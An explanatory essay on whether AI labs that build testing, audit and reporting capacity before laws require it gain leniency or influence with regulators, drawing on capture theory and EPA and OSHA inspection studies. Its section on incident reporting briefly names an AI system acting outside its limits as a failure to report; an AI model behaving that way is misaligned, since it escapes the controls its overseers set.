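# Does building oversight infrastructure early change how AI labs and regulators relate?

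## What counts as building oversight early, and what could it change?

Oversight infrastructure is the people, tests, written rules and outside access that let someone check a firm's risks. A law may eventually require it through a mandate, which is a legal duty, with penalties, to test, report or submit to an audit. Early builders are firms that set up the infrastructure before any mandate exists. They have included drug companies, banks and, since 2023, companies that develop the most capable ("frontier") AI models. What an early builder gains depends on the public bodies that regulate it or will one day do so.

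In 2023, a hypothetical AI lab hired a team to test whether its models could help someone make a weapon or break into a computer network. It published rules on which test results would stop a release, and it let outsiders try the models before customers did. A second hypothetical lab did none of this until a law took effect in 2026, then did all of it by the deadline. An inspector who visits both labs the day after the deadline finds the same practices in place, but the first lab also has three years of test records, staff whom officials know by name, and methods that the drafters of the law may have copied. This history may or may not change how the inspector treats the two labs.

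Deadlines can fall on early and late firms alike. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that six US companies agreed with the White House in December 2026 that, by the end of the month, they would form internal teams to monitor model safety and hire outside auditors. Several of the six had run safety teams for years but got the same deadline as the rest.

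### What each part lets a regulator see

An AI lab's oversight infrastructure has five main parts, and an outsider has to take more on trust with some than with others.

An in-house evaluation team tests models for dangerous capabilities, usually before release. Its records can show a regulator what the lab knew and when, if the lab hands them over. But the lab picks the tests, runs them and writes up the results. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), which proposes outside scrutiny of the leading developers, likens this to firms "checking their own homework". It points out that public information rarely includes exact test conditions or reveals whether the company softened or withheld a bad result.

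A safety framework is an AI lab's published rules on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it does when it finds them. If those rules set a threshold, regulators can ask whether the lab broke its own rule by releasing a risky model, rather than only second-guess its judgement.

Third-party evaluation shows whether a lab's results hold up when a body outside the lab tests its model. How much it shows depends on the evaluator's access. Brundage and colleagues write that most outside assessments rely on public information and products that anyone can use. When a developer gives more access, it usually does so through a one-off contract whose terms are rarely public, and it keeps considerable influence over timing, scope and publication.

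An audit is an outside check of whether a firm follows stated rules, rather than a test of its product. It can catch a lab whose staff skip required steps even though its model passes every test. Brundage and colleagues use the word more broadly, to include verifying a company's safety claims and examining things that model tests don't cover, such as information security and the use of unreleased models inside the company. They grade audits on four levels of assurance. At the lower levels, the auditor relies on what the company supplies and can draw conclusions mainly about one system. At the highest, the auditor could rule out serious deception by the company. They judged that the best practice of early 2026 was at the lowest level and that the upper two were not yet feasible. So a regulator who hears that a lab has hired an auditor learns little without knowing how much the auditor may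 see.

Incident reporting lets regulators find out about failures the tests missed, such as a stolen model, serious misuse, or a system that acted outside its limits. It works only if the lab notices the failure and admits it.

### Who does the regulating

In AI, "the regulator" can mean several different bodies, and only some of them can punish developers. The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises developers of general-purpose models under the EU's AI Act, which allows the Commission to fine them. In California, a 2025 law on frontier AI requires developers to report serious safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services and allows the attorney general to seek penalties from those who break it.

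Other bodies mainly test models. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, does so with the developers' agreement. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), in the Commerce Department, does similar work. Its director resigned in July 2026 after three months in the job, as TechNews' *美商務部 AI 測試機構首長請辭，川普 AI 政策再添變數* (2026) reported. By October the department's testing body was called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), apparently the same centre renamed. The administration was planning to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which relayed a report by The Information. A month later PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) described a request that the centre's officials report informally to a White House office, and concerns about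 the centre's independence. A lab that has spent years earning the trust of particular officials can lose the benefit when they leave.

Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, chairs the White House task force, the Super Intelligence Force. Its December deadlines add dates to a four-point accord from September 2026, which Duball describes as a self-regulatory arrangement in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. The signatories were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which Duball lists as xAI. The pledges are voluntary, and Stan notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

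These differences limit what an early builder can hope for. Supervisory relief means fewer inspections, lighter penalties or faster approvals for a firm the regulator trusts. A body that cannot inspect, punish or approve cannot offer this relief. The testing institutes can give a lab information, attention and perhaps a chance to be heard when somebody drafts a standard.

### Four possible outcomes

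| Outcome | What it means | What an observer would see |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperation | The firm shows the regulator more than the law requires, and the regulator answers with supervisory relief or shared information | The early builder gets fewer inspections, smaller fines or quicker decisions than a similar firm that built late |
| Influence over standards | The firm's own methods or wording turn up in the rules that later bind its industry | A test or passage in the rule matches an older company document |
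| Regulatory capture | The industry, through its own efforts, directs regulation, in law or in practice, away from the public interest and towards its own | A rule or its enforcement falls short of a stated public purpose, and records show that the industry worked for that result |
| No change, or open conflict | The regulator treats early and late builders alike, or goes after the early builder | Equal rates of inspection and penalty, or a lawsuit against a firm with a long record of oversight |

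Several of these can happen to the same firm. A regulator might adopt a lab's testing method, inspect the lab less often for some years, and then take it to court.

Some of the signs are also hard to observe. To show that a company influenced a standard, someone has to compare the published rule with the company's document. The White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing frontier models in August 2026 without releasing the text, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Until the text is released, outsiders cannot tell whose methods it contains.

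It is also easy to credit a company with influence too soon. In October 2026 the AI company Scale published DualChem, a benchmark it produced through a partnership with CAISSI. According to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026), the benchmark is meant to help government agencies judge the risk of AI models in chemistry. Officials can now use a private company's test, but this will count as influence over standards only if a rule requires developers to run or pass it.

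### When influence becomes capture

Whether influence already amounts to capture depends on the definition, and the best-known definitions differ. *Regulatory Capture* (Dal Bó, 2006), a review of the economics literature, gives a wide definition and a narrow one. Under the wide definition, capture is any process through which special interests affect what the state does. Under the narrow one, it is the process through which regulated monopolies "end up manipulating the state agencies that are ...". Dickinson (2026) quotes both in *Law Proofing the Future*.

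The wide sense of capture is no use here because it counts every case of influence over standards, even when a lab offers a good test and the regulator adopts it because it is good. The narrow sense is better, since a regulator can take advice without being manipulated, but using it still requires a way to tell advice from manipulation.

Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, supply one. On their account, anyone who alleges capture ought to show three things:

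1. an account of the public interest that is definite enough for evidence or argument to prove it wrong;
2. a shift of policy away from that interest and towards the industry's;
3. intent and action by the industry, effective enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of the shift.

The public interest is hard to define. Carpenter and Moss decline to choose whether to define it by the repeated decisions of democratic majorities or by the calculations of welfare economics. In ProMarket, Carpenter suggests one workable standard, the statutes that Congress has passed, the president has signed and the courts have upheld. This standard is often unavailable for early builders, who by definition act before the mandate exists. A critic who says that a lab bent the rules in its favor then has to defend some other account of what the public needed.

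Carpenter and Moss call the fact that an industry benefits from a rule "deeply insufficient" to show the shift, because the benefit can come from coincidence, from a mistake or as a by-product of a rule that serves the public. They discuss a case close to that of an AI lab with a testing programme. In 1992 the economist W. Kip Viscusi observed that large textile firms had stopped asking for changes to the federal limits on cotton dust once they complied with them. He explained that the cost of complying kept newcomers out. Carpenter and Moss reply that the same silence would follow from inertia, from the many points at which American institutions can block a change, or from broad public support for the limits.

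Dickinson applies Viscusi's argument to technology companies. Dominant firms, he writes, often promote standards that mirror their own internal practices, knowing that rivals with fewer resources will struggle to comply. This may well be true, and it gives those firms a motive. Where there is a lobbying record, there is also evidence that they acted. But neither shows that the standard left the public worse off. Dickinson's larger aim is to argue against technology-specific lawmaking, and Carpenter and Moss specifically warn against going from suspected capture to no regulation.

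Dickinson's fullest example comes closer to passing the test. In 2018 California's legislators rushed through a consumer privacy law to head off a ballot initiative, relying in part on language from lobbyists and industry insiders that softened the requirements. This example includes industry action and, by his account, a shift. It is weakest in its baseline, which is what voters wanted. They never got to vote on the initiative, and Dickinson adds that their preferences might not have made good policy anyway.

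Documents that look damning may settle only one of the three parts. In an 1892 letter, the railroad lawyer Richard Olney advised a railroad president not to try to abolish the Interstate Commerce Commission, the first federal regulator of the railroads, predicting that it would come to take "the business and railroad view of things". Scholars have cited the letter ever since as evidence of capture, but Carpenter and Moss observe that it shows only what one interested observer predicted. A memo in which an AI executive hoped for a friendly regulator would be equally limited as evidence.

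Capture also varies in strength and direction. It is weak when industry influence reduces the benefits of regulation but still leaves the public better off than with no regulation, and strong when the public would be better off if the rules were scrapped or wholly replaced. The older theory was about rules that shut out competitors. Carpenter and Moss add "corrosive" capture, in which firms get rules or enforcement weakened. One route is federal preemption, in which a national law or order overrides state laws on the same matter. In the 1990s and early 2000s, two federal banking agencies used it to exempt the institutions they supervised from state mortgage laws. Forestalling, which is voluntary action taken to make a law less likely or weaker, could also end in corrosive capture if all three parts of the test are met.

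Borges, in *Regulation and Regulatory Capture*, distinguishes capture while officials are writing the rules from capture after the rules take effect. Firms that shaped a rule to suit themselves can simply obey it, so an early builder's clean compliance record is not evidence that it didn't influence the rule.

### The selection effect

Even if the record shows that regulators treat early builders better, building early may not be the reason, because better firms may be more likely to build early. A small invented example shows how large this selection effect can be.

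A hypothetical industry has 100 safe firms and 100 unsafe ones. Eighty of the safe firms and 20 of the unsafe ones build oversight early. Each year the regulator penalises 5 per cent of the safe firms and 25 per cent of the unsafe ones, regardless of who built oversight early.

| | Safe firms | Unsafe firms | Firms penalised in a year | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early builders | 80 | 20 | 4 + 5 = 9 | 9% |
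| All others | 20 | 80 | 1 + 20 = 21 | 21% |

The regulator penalises early builders less than half as often as other firms, although building early made no difference to any firm. Among safe firms, the penalty rate is 5 per cent for both early builders and the others.

If building did halve a firm's chance of a penalty, the early builders' rate would drop from 9 to 4.5 per cent, and the gap between the groups would widen from 12 points to 16.5. Building would account for only 4.5 of those points, so crediting it with the whole gap would overstate its effect almost fourfold.

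The bias can also run the other way. If the riskiest firms build oversight first because they have the most to fear, early builders will look worse than the rest even where building helps. This is plausible in AI, where the labs with the most capable models have the most to test and attract the most scrutiny.

Researchers can try to get around the problem by comparing firms that had similar safety records before any of them built oversight infrastructure, following the same firm before and after it built, or finding cases in which something other than a firm's own character determined whether it built. These methods work best with many firms. Six companies signed the White House accord, too few for statistical adjustment to help much, so research on AI labs has to rely largely on documents and dates.

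## Why would a firm pay for oversight before the law requires it?

Some reasons have nothing to do with regulators. Accidents are expensive, and some customers will pay more for a product they believe is safe. Denicolò (2008), in *A signaling model of environmental overcompliance*, doubts that customer demand explains much of why firms exceed legal requirements when customers can't see what the firm is doing, as with a cleaner process inside a factory. Customers can't see most of an AI lab's oversight infrastructure either.

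Economists and legal scholars have suggested four motives that involve the regulator. A firm may want to forestall a law, burden its rivals, prove a claim that others wouldn't accept on its word alone, or build a cooperative relationship with an agency that could punish it.

### Forestalling a law

People who want a law passed have to learn about the problem, find allies and lobby, and they will do this only if they expect the law to be worth the effort. Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (2000), in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare*, use this fact to model corporate environmental policy. Firms first decide how much to clean up voluntarily. The public sees what they have done and decides whether organising is worth the effort. If it organises, both sides lobby and the outcome is a mandate; otherwise, it gets only the voluntary clean-up.

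Suppose a law would give the public a benefit of 25 and campaigning for it would cost 10. If firms voluntarily provide something worth 12, the law would add another 13, so the campaign is still worthwhile. If they provide something worth just over 15, the law would add slightly less than 10, and the campaign stops.

Whether firms want to prevent a law depends on what it would cost them. Suppose they would spend 2 fighting the law and then 10 obeying it, while a voluntary programme that prevents it costs 5. Volunteering saves them 7. The public is also slightly better off than if it had paid for a campaign to pass the law, even though the firms do much less than the law would have required.

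The size of the voluntary programme depends on how easily the public can organise. If organising costs 20, a programme worth more than 5 is enough to stop the campaign. If it costs more than 25, there is no threat of a campaign, so the firms have no reason to offer anything.

Maxwell and colleagues tested this with data on toxic releases in US states, using membership of conservation groups as a measure of the threat of regulation. Releases fell faster where membership was higher, as the model predicts. But people in those states may also have been more demanding customers or elected stricter officials, which could explain the faster decline. The result also doesn't show that firms prevented a law that would otherwise have passed.

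In the model, forestalling is not always good for both sides. One condition is that the voluntary action must not reduce what the public could win by campaigning. Suppose a programme worth 4 lets firms persuade legislators that the problem is mostly solved, so that a campaign could now secure a total benefit of 13. After paying 10 to organise, the public would have 3, so it settles for the 4. If the firms had done nothing, it would have had 15. The result also depends on counting the costs of political influence. In the original example, the public gets a benefit of 15 instead of 25, and it breaks even only because it keeps the 10 it would have spent on organising.

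The arithmetic also depends on people knowing what the voluntary action is worth. If they mistake a programme worth 5 for one worth 16, they will give up a campaign that would have left them better off. People can easily make that mistake about a lab's in-house safety tests.

Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2019), in *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, ran survey experiments on voters, environmental activists and government officials, three groups that can press for a law. Respondents read scenarios describing companies' voluntary environmental programmes. Relatively modest programmes reduced demand for stricter public rules in all three groups, even among the activists. A firm may therefore be able to reduce pressure for a law without offering anything close to what the law would require.

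The effect was strongest when every company in the industry joined, which seriously limits what one early builder can achieve. There is also a free-rider problem, because the volunteer pays for the programme while all its competitors benefit from the absence of a law. A joint pledge like the six-company White House accord of September 2026 is therefore more likely to forestall a law than one lab's testing team. However, the experiments measured what people said about scenarios, and a legislator responding to a recent scandal may be harder to placate than a survey respondent.

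### Raising rivals' costs

Some firms may build oversight early to forestall a law, while others may build it early and then hope the law passes.

If a testing programme cost $20 million a year regardless of company size, a company with $10 billion in revenue would spend 0.2 per cent of its revenue on it. A start-up with $40 million in revenue would spend half, which would probably put it out of business. If the large company already runs the programme, a law requiring it would add almost nothing to the company's costs.

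*Raising Rivals' Costs* (Salop and Scheffman, 1983) showed how a firm can profit by burdening its competitors. For example, a mandatory product standard may shut out rivals while being "virtually costless to the predator". The paper compares this with predatory pricing, in which a large firm sells at a loss until its competitors give up, for an uncertain gain later. Raising rivals' costs can be profitable immediately, even if no rival leaves the market, and is often hard to reverse.

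Their formal model has one dominant firm and many small ones. Each small firm produces until the cost of one more unit, its marginal cost, equals the price. A rule that raises this cost makes the small firms produce less, which raises the price and leaves more of the demand for the dominant firm. The dominant firm gains if the price it can charge for its original output rises by more than its average cost does. Suppose the rule adds 4 to the small firms' marginal cost and 1 to the dominant firm's average cost. If customers have few alternatives and the price rises by 2, the dominant firm gains. If customers would rather go without and the price can rise by only 0.5, the rule costs it money.

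This doesn't quite fit the testing programme, whose cost is fixed. A fixed cost doesn't make the next unit more expensive to produce, but it can push a firm out of the market or keep it from entering. Salop and Scheffman mention this possibility but don't develop it. *Raising Rivals' Fixed Costs* (Hviid and Olczak, 2015) develops it and finds that a firm can profit from an increase in fixed costs even if its own rise by as much as its rivals', or more.

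A firm can profit from backing a rule that raises its own costs if the rule drives out a competitor. In a numerical example, a firm alone in a market earns 36 before fixed costs, each of two firms earns 16, and each of three earns 9. Fixed costs are 10 per firm, so the market supports two firms, which each make a profit of 6. A new rule then adds 7 to each firm's fixed costs. Both firms would now lose 1 if they stayed, so one leaves, and the other's profit more than triples to 36 minus 17, or 19.

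The scheme works only if the firm that pushed for the rule is the one that stays in the market. Hviid and Olczak argue that its rivals can infer that it will stay, since no firm would raise its own costs in order to quit. A firm that built oversight early has an additional advantage because it has already spent much of the money and can't get it back by leaving.

There is evidence that regulation often falls harder on small firms. Moorman, Du and Mela (2005), in *The Effect of Standardized Information on Firm Survival and Marketing Strategies*, list earlier studies which found that US worker-safety standards hurt large unionised firms less than small non-unionised ones, and that the ban on broadcast cigarette advertising hurt smaller firms more. But the burden does not always follow size. Water-pollution standards for pulp and paper imposed uniform costs on 80 per cent of the industry and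 excessive costs on the rest.

Lobbying may reveal motives that findings like these don't. Hviid and Olczak cite a case from the 1970s, when US makers of brand-name drugs lobbied for regulation that would disadvantage generic producers. Critics have accused AI labs of lobbying for rules that would disadvantage their competitors too. A rule could be worth having even if a firm clearly supports it to hurt competitors. In these models, customers lose mainly through higher prices, and Salop and Scheffman allow that customers may gain overall if the strategy also makes them value the product more. A testing rule could also prevent accidents that hurt people who never bought the product.

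### Signalling

A regulator learns nothing by asking a firm whether it is safe, because every firm will say yes, and unsafe firms want to be believed even more than safe ones do. The regulator might learn something if the firm pays for an expensive audit, provided that the audit would cost an unsafe firm more.

Suppose a regulator supervises firms it trusts more lightly, and this is worth 10 to any firm. An audit costs a safe firm 4, mostly in fees and staff time. It costs an unsafe firm 14, because the firm would have to fix or hide many problems before letting the auditors in. Safe firms then buy the audit and unsafe firms don't, so the regulator can tell them apart by who has one. Economists call this a separating equilibrium. It requires the value of lighter supervision to lie between the two costs.

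Audits can fail to separate safe firms from unsafe ones in two ways. First, if the auditor sees only what the company chooses to supply, passing might cost an unsafe firm 6 instead of 14, so it will buy the audit too. In this pooling outcome, every firm has a certificate, so the certificate doesn't help the regulator tell which firms are safe. Second, the regulator can offer too much relief. If relief is worth 20, even the demanding audit at 14 is worth buying for an unsafe firm. A regulator who rewards audits generously without making them harder will attract the firms it most needs to watch. Once the regulator notices, it has no reason to keep granting relief, and without it safe firms have no reason to keep paying for audits.

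The AI audits of early 2026 may be closer to the cheap audit in this example than to the demanding one, judging by how Brundage and colleagues grade them. A firm that builds oversight early to stand out would do better to give outsiders access that a careless lab could not risk giving.

In Denicolò's model, a firm sends a different message, that complying with a stricter environmental rule would be cheap. The government wants the rule only if this is true, but only the firm and its competitor know the cost. The firm is better than its competitor at using the clean technology. It would profit from the rule even if compliance were expensive, because the rule would hurt the competitor more. The government therefore has no reason to believe the firm when it says that compliance is cheap.

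The firm can adopt the clean technology before the law requires it, giving up some profit in the meantime. This sacrifice may not be worthwhile if compliance is expensive, so when the government sees the firm make it, it concludes that compliance is probably cheap and imposes the rule on everybody. The firm then earns back the lost profit at its competitor's expense.

Early adoption can mislead the government about the cost of compliance. In some possible outcomes, a firm that knows compliance is expensive sometimes adopts the technology anyway, hoping to prompt regulation, and the government may then regulate when it shouldn't. If high-cost firms always copied low-cost firms, the government would learn nothing from early adoption and would keep to its original decision not to regulate.

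Denicolò expects early action to invite tougher law, whereas a firm that tries to forestall regulation acts early to prevent it. He notes that voluntary action has often come before stricter regulation, and that some companies that did more than the law required, including the chemical company DuPont and the oil company Arco, then asked for more regulation. The same could apply to AI. If one lab has run dangerous-capability tests for three years and is still in business, another lab will have trouble convincing legislators that such tests are unworkable.

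### Cooperation backed by a threat

In *Responsive Regulation* (1992), the economist Ian Ayres and the criminologist John Braithwaite advise agencies to start with persuasion, punish firms that take advantage of it, and forgive them when they reform. A firm that builds oversight early can expect easy treatment from such an agency, but only as long as the firm behaves well.

Ayres and Braithwaite (1992), in *Responsive Regulation*, take part of their argument from the political scientist John Scholz, who treated enforcement as a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Both sides do well if the firm complies in good faith and the agency doesn't take it to court over every lapse. But the firm is tempted to cheat a lenient agency, and the agency is tempted to punish a firm harshly even when it has been open. Each has reason to give in if they meet only once, but if they keep meeting, each can play tit-for-tat,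 which means cooperating until the other side stops, then retaliating until it cooperates again. The firm can retaliate too, for example by keeping worse records after the agency uses its test records against it.

Scholz assumed that firms care only about money. Ayres and Braithwaite think that many managers also want to do what is right, or to obey the law because it is the law. In his fieldwork in nursing homes, Braithwaite found owners who agreed to costly improvements where inspectors never prosecuted anyone, and others who met a dismal minimum standard and kept the rest of the money. His data don't show how common each type was, but Ayres and Braithwaite argue that this doesn't matter much, because tit-for-tat works for both. Punishing first insults conscientious owners and wastes money on litigation, while persuasion alone lets the others go unpunished.

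For this to work, the agency needs penalties that it would really use. Ayres and Braithwaite arrange them in a pyramid:

- persuasion, where most of the work happens;
- a warning letter;
- civil fines;
- criminal prosecution;
- suspension of the firm's licence or a temporary shutdown;
- permanent loss of the licence.

An agency that can only punish a firm by closing it will hardly ever dare to do so, and the firm knows this. Starting with smaller penalties makes the threat of closure believable. Escalating penalties also address other researchers' objection that firms can save money by stalling and haggling over compliance. Stalling won't save them money if every delay brings a heavier penalty and more inspections.

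Ayres and Braithwaite's boldest claim is that a regulator with harsher powers can be gentler. A study of 96 Australian agencies offers some support. It found a group that had enormous powers, such as taking over a bank or halting an oil rig, but almost never used them. Ayres and Braithwaite concede that the study couldn't show whether these agencies achieved more than others did. An agency that never uses its powers may be feared, or it may have been captured by the industry it regulates, and outsiders would struggle to tell which.

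They propose a second pyramid for whole industries, which rises from self-regulation through what they call enforced self-regulation to detailed government rules with automatic penalties. Under enforced self-regulation, each firm writes its own rules, a public body ratifies them, and the state enforces them if the firm fails to. A lab's safety framework could become a mandate this way, and the lab would keep much of its influence over the wording. Braithwaite, in *Responsive regulation*, a later summary of the theory, adds that industry leaders can improve on existing self-regulation and then pull the laggards up towards their standards.

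Building oversight early also affects who the regulator can talk to inside a firm. Braithwaite often saw coal-mine safety directors and heads of nursing take an inspector aside to point out a danger that head office had refused to pay to fix. The inspector would then insist on the repair, and head office would pay for it. A firm without a safety director has nobody to do this. An in-house evaluation team at an AI lab could do the same, so a lab that hires one may cooperate with regulators more than its executives intended.

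The theory's proponents recognise that friendly, repeated contact between the same few people is also how regulatory capture develops. They propose bringing in a third party, such as a union or citizens' group, with enough information and standing to challenge both sides. Braithwaite argues that without third parties, regulation "will be captured and corrupted by money power". A private arrangement between a lab and a government testing body would fail this requirement, however well the two got on.

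A testing body would also lack the upper part of the enforcement pyramid, because it has no penalties of its own and any law it threatened to seek from the legislature would be slow and uncertain. Even agencies with legal powers may not have the skill to use them well. *Consequences of tit-for-tat enforcement* (2019) links the chances that tit-for-tat enforcement will succeed to the regulator's institutional capacity to narrow the gap between the law and the moral views of the people it regulates.

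### Telling the motives apart

One firm can have several of these motives, and the same event can fit more than one. If a tough law follows early action, the action may have encouraged the law, or it may have been meant to prevent the law and failed. It may also have partly succeeded, because the law might otherwise have been tougher. Some firms just see a law coming and prepare for it. Denicolò cites earlier research on two US laws, the 1987 appliance-efficiency act and the 1990 Clean Air Act amendments. Companies acted before the rules tightened, and the researchers found it hard to tell whether the companies meant to influence the standard or only anticipated it.

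A firm's lobbying is therefore often more informative than when it hired its testers. The table lists other signs to look for, and its last row covers firms that built oversight early for ordinary business reasons.

| Motive | What should follow | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Forestalling | The law is late, weak or absent, above all where most of the industry joined in | The early builder lobbied for a strict law |
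| Raising rivals' costs | The early builder asks for a mandate close to its own practice, and small rivals leave or stay out | It supports exemptions for small firms |
| Signalling that the firm is safe | Supervisory relief goes to firms whose audits an unsafe firm could not cheaply pass | Superficial audits earn as much relief as demanding ones |
| Signalling that a rule is affordable | Lawmakers cite the early builder's experience and pass a tougher law | The law is no tougher than where nobody built early |
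| Cooperation backed by a threat | Relief lasts while the firm complies, and penalties escalate if it stops | Relief continues after serious violations, or the regulator punishes firms that cooperate |
| Business reasons only | The regulator treats early and late builders alike | Early builders fare better than late builders with similar safety records |

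## Do firms that police themselves get inspected less?

The best evidence on whether firms that police themselves get inspected less comes from American factories. Environmental and workplace regulators have kept records of their inspections at thousands of plants, so researchers can compare plants that joined a voluntary programme with plants that didn't. Most of these studies find that participants were inspected somewhat less, though the effect is uneven. It is harder to establish whether the firms had earned this relief.

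### Relief that the agency said it would not give

In 1991 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) asked companies to cut their releases of 17 toxic chemicals from 1988 levels by a third by 1992 and by half by 1995. It named the programme 33/50 after these targets. It eventually invited 10,167 firms, and 1,294 joined. Each member had to file a plan for reducing its emissions, but the EPA could not enforce the targets. The agency also called the programme "enforcement neutral", meaning that members would get no relief from normal enforcement and firms that stayed out would get no special scrutiny.

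Innes and Sam (2008), in *Voluntary Pollution Reductions and the Enforcement of Environmental Law*, tested whether regulators kept to this. They followed 319 manufacturers with 1,257 facilities from 1989 to 1995. The EPA had invited all of these firms to join in 1991 and about half had accepted, so the comparison group was the firms that declined. Innes and Sam looked at inspections and enforcement actions under the Clean Air Act, the main US law on air pollution. They adjusted for the firm's size and industry, the facility's earlier violations, and conditions in its county and state. They estimated that by 1995 membership had reduced a facility's chance of an inspection in a given year by 26 per cent and of an enforcement action by 44 per cent.

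Firms that regulators already watched closely were more likely to join. In 1989 and 1990, inspectors made about 13 visits to the average member and fewer than three to the average non-member. In those years, 42 per cent of members faced an enforcement action, compared with 10 per cent of non-members. Members were much larger, which explains part of the gap. But after adjusting for size, Innes and Sam estimated that an enforcement action in those years made a firm about 12 percentage points more likely to join. These firms had the most to gain from gentler treatment, so they may have expected it despite the EPA's denial.

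Selection effects usually make firms that build oversight early look better, but the 33/50 program attracted firms with more past enforcement trouble. Innes and Sam therefore modelled the decision to join and tested whether the unmeasured traits that influenced it also affected inspections. They found no statistical evidence that those traits did.

The unadjusted figures are less conclusive. They are the share of facilities with at least one inspection or enforcement action in an average year.

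| | Members, 1989–91 | Members, 1992–95 | Non-members, 1989–91 | Non-members, 1992–95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inspection | 32.3% | 30.2% | 25.4% | 28.2% |
| Enforcement action | 5.2% | 7.5% | 6.1% | 10.6% |

If regulators inspected members less because they had joined, that would explain why the inspection rate fell for members while it rose for everyone else. But some firms probably joined after two unusually bad years, and their inspection rates would have moved back towards normal anyway. Statistical adjustment reduces this problem but doesn't remove it, because Innes and Sam could not compare each facility strictly with its own past in their models of inspections.

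The average number of inspections per facility, as opposed to the chance of having at least one, rose by the same amount in both groups. Innes and Sam argue that inspectors were shifting their attention to larger firms in those years, so members would have seen a bigger rise without the programme. After adjusting for size and other factors, they estimate that membership cut the number of inspections by 37 per cent, though this estimate depends on how good the adjustment is. The effect also varied by year. Inspections didn't fall until 1993, and the drop in enforcement actions was statistically significant in 1992 and 1995 but not in 1993 or 1994.

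### Firms that report themselves

Members of the 33/50 program promised to pollute less. The EPA's Audit Policy, which began in 1995, is closer to oversight infrastructure because a facility sets up regular audits of its own compliance with environmental law. If an audit finds a violation, the facility has 21 days to tell the EPA and, in most cases, 60 days to correct it. In return, the EPA reduces or waives the penalty and gives a loose assurance that it won't refer the case for criminal prosecution. The policy excludes repeated violations and those that caused serious harm.

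Confessing to a violation is riskier than signing a pledge because it may draw attention to the rest of the plant. That risk might deter firms with a lot to hide, so a confession could suggest that a firm has few other violations. Toffel and Short (2008), in *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up*, asked EPA inspectors how they would view a facility that reported itself. One would be less suspicious of it, but another would be more suspicious, reasoning that a facility that makes a mistake in one area is probably making mistakes in others.

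Toffel and Short found that facilities that reported themselves had 17 per cent fewer Clean Air Act inspections afterwards than the trend among similar facilities would have predicted. They matched each of 688 self-reporting facilities to others that had not reported themselves, were in the same industry, and had exactly the same numbers of inspections, violations and enforcement actions in each of the two previous years. This gave a matched sample of 19,986 facilities. They compared each facility's inspections before and after, which removes the effect of anything about the facility that stays constant, such as its location.

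This is better evidence than the 33/50 result because both groups had been through equally good or bad years, so a drift back towards normal should have affected them alike. But matching can't rule out another change at the same time. For example, a new plant manager might have started the audits and also replaced leaking valves, and inspectors might have stayed away because they noticed the new valves rather than because of the audits.

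Only facilities with clean records seem to have benefited. If a facility had no violation or enforcement action in the year it reported itself or in the two years before, its inspections fell by 23 per cent compared with similar facilities that reported nothing. Toffel and Short found no sign of a drop for facilities with a recent violation or enforcement action. Self-reporting apparently improved a firm's reputation only if it was already good.

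Stafford (2007), in *Should you turn yourself in?*, found the opposite pattern in hazardous-waste enforcement. Facilities that used the Audit Policy were again less likely to be inspected later, but those with good records benefited less than those with poor ones. Both results could be right, since different laws have different inspectors, and a facility with a spotless hazardous-waste record may already get so few inspections that there is little left to cut. Toffel and Short also point out that Stafford covered only a two-year period. Still, we can't yet conclude that firms everywhere need a clean record to get fewer inspections.

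Firms may also have risked little by confessing. *Corporate self-policing and the environment* compared all 551 companies that used the policy between October 1998 and September 2000 with a random sample of 551 that had broken environmental law in the same period but hadn't used it. It found that the users were more likely to be large companies, and that they more often disclosed a failure to file a report than an illegal emission or a breach of a permit. Careless firms can also admit to reporting failures with little risk.

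### Routine visits and visits after an accident

Regulators may also inspect a plant less because it is clean, whether or not it has any auditors. Decker (2005), in *Do Regulators Respond to Voluntary Pollution Control Efforts?*, examined plants in four manufacturing industries that state regulators inspected often. He compared the toxic chemicals each plant released per unit of output, using a public register called the Toxics Release Inventory. Plants with lower releases had fewer inspections in two of the industries, but not in the other two. A plant's record of obeying the law and its releases of regulated pollutants also influenced how often inspectors came.

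Decker also found that pulp and paper plants had fewer inspections when they provided a larger share of a state's manufacturing jobs. States may hesitate to trouble a big employer, and big firms are also the most likely to join voluntary programmes. A comparison that ignores size could therefore mistake leniency towards big employers for a reward for joining. However, Decker found no such effect in the other industries, and in the 33/50 data larger firms had more inspections than smaller ones.

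The chemical industry's programme, Responsible Care, is a different kind of test because the regulator had no part in running it. The industry's trade association, now called the American Chemistry Council, started it in 1989 in response to the public's poor opinion of the industry (Lenox 2004, *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*). Members agreed to follow codes of management practice. Jennifer Nash, who surveyed such codes, observes that trade associations have imposed them only in industries that citizens and governments see as unsafe, untrustworthy or lacking in self-control, a description that might also fit AI developers.

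In *Does Voluntary Self-Regulation Provide Regulatory Relief?*, Li and Khanna (2018) examined whether the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which inspects American workplaces, treated members more leniently than chemical firms outside the programme. They separated planned inspections from the rest. Other inspections follow an event at the site, such as an accident or a worker's complaint, so a member could have fewer of them simply by being safer. Planned inspections don't depend on the site's current performance, so if members get fewer of those, OSHA is probably being more lenient with them.

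Frequent inspections might themselves have pushed firms to join Responsible Care. An earlier version of the work, *Does Voluntary Regulation Provide Regulatory Relief?* (Li and Khanna, 2016), addressed this with a control function. This method first estimates how likely each firm was to join from its recorded traits. It then adds the unexplained part of each firm's decision to the analysis of inspections as a proxy for unrecorded traits.

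Members had fewer planned inspections than non-members, and the ones they had may have been more lenient. But their overall chance of being inspected was no lower, because unplanned inspections continued. So membership reduced only the inspections that OSHA was free to skip. An AI lab that a regulator trusts might similarly avoid some routine checks but still face a full investigation after an incident.

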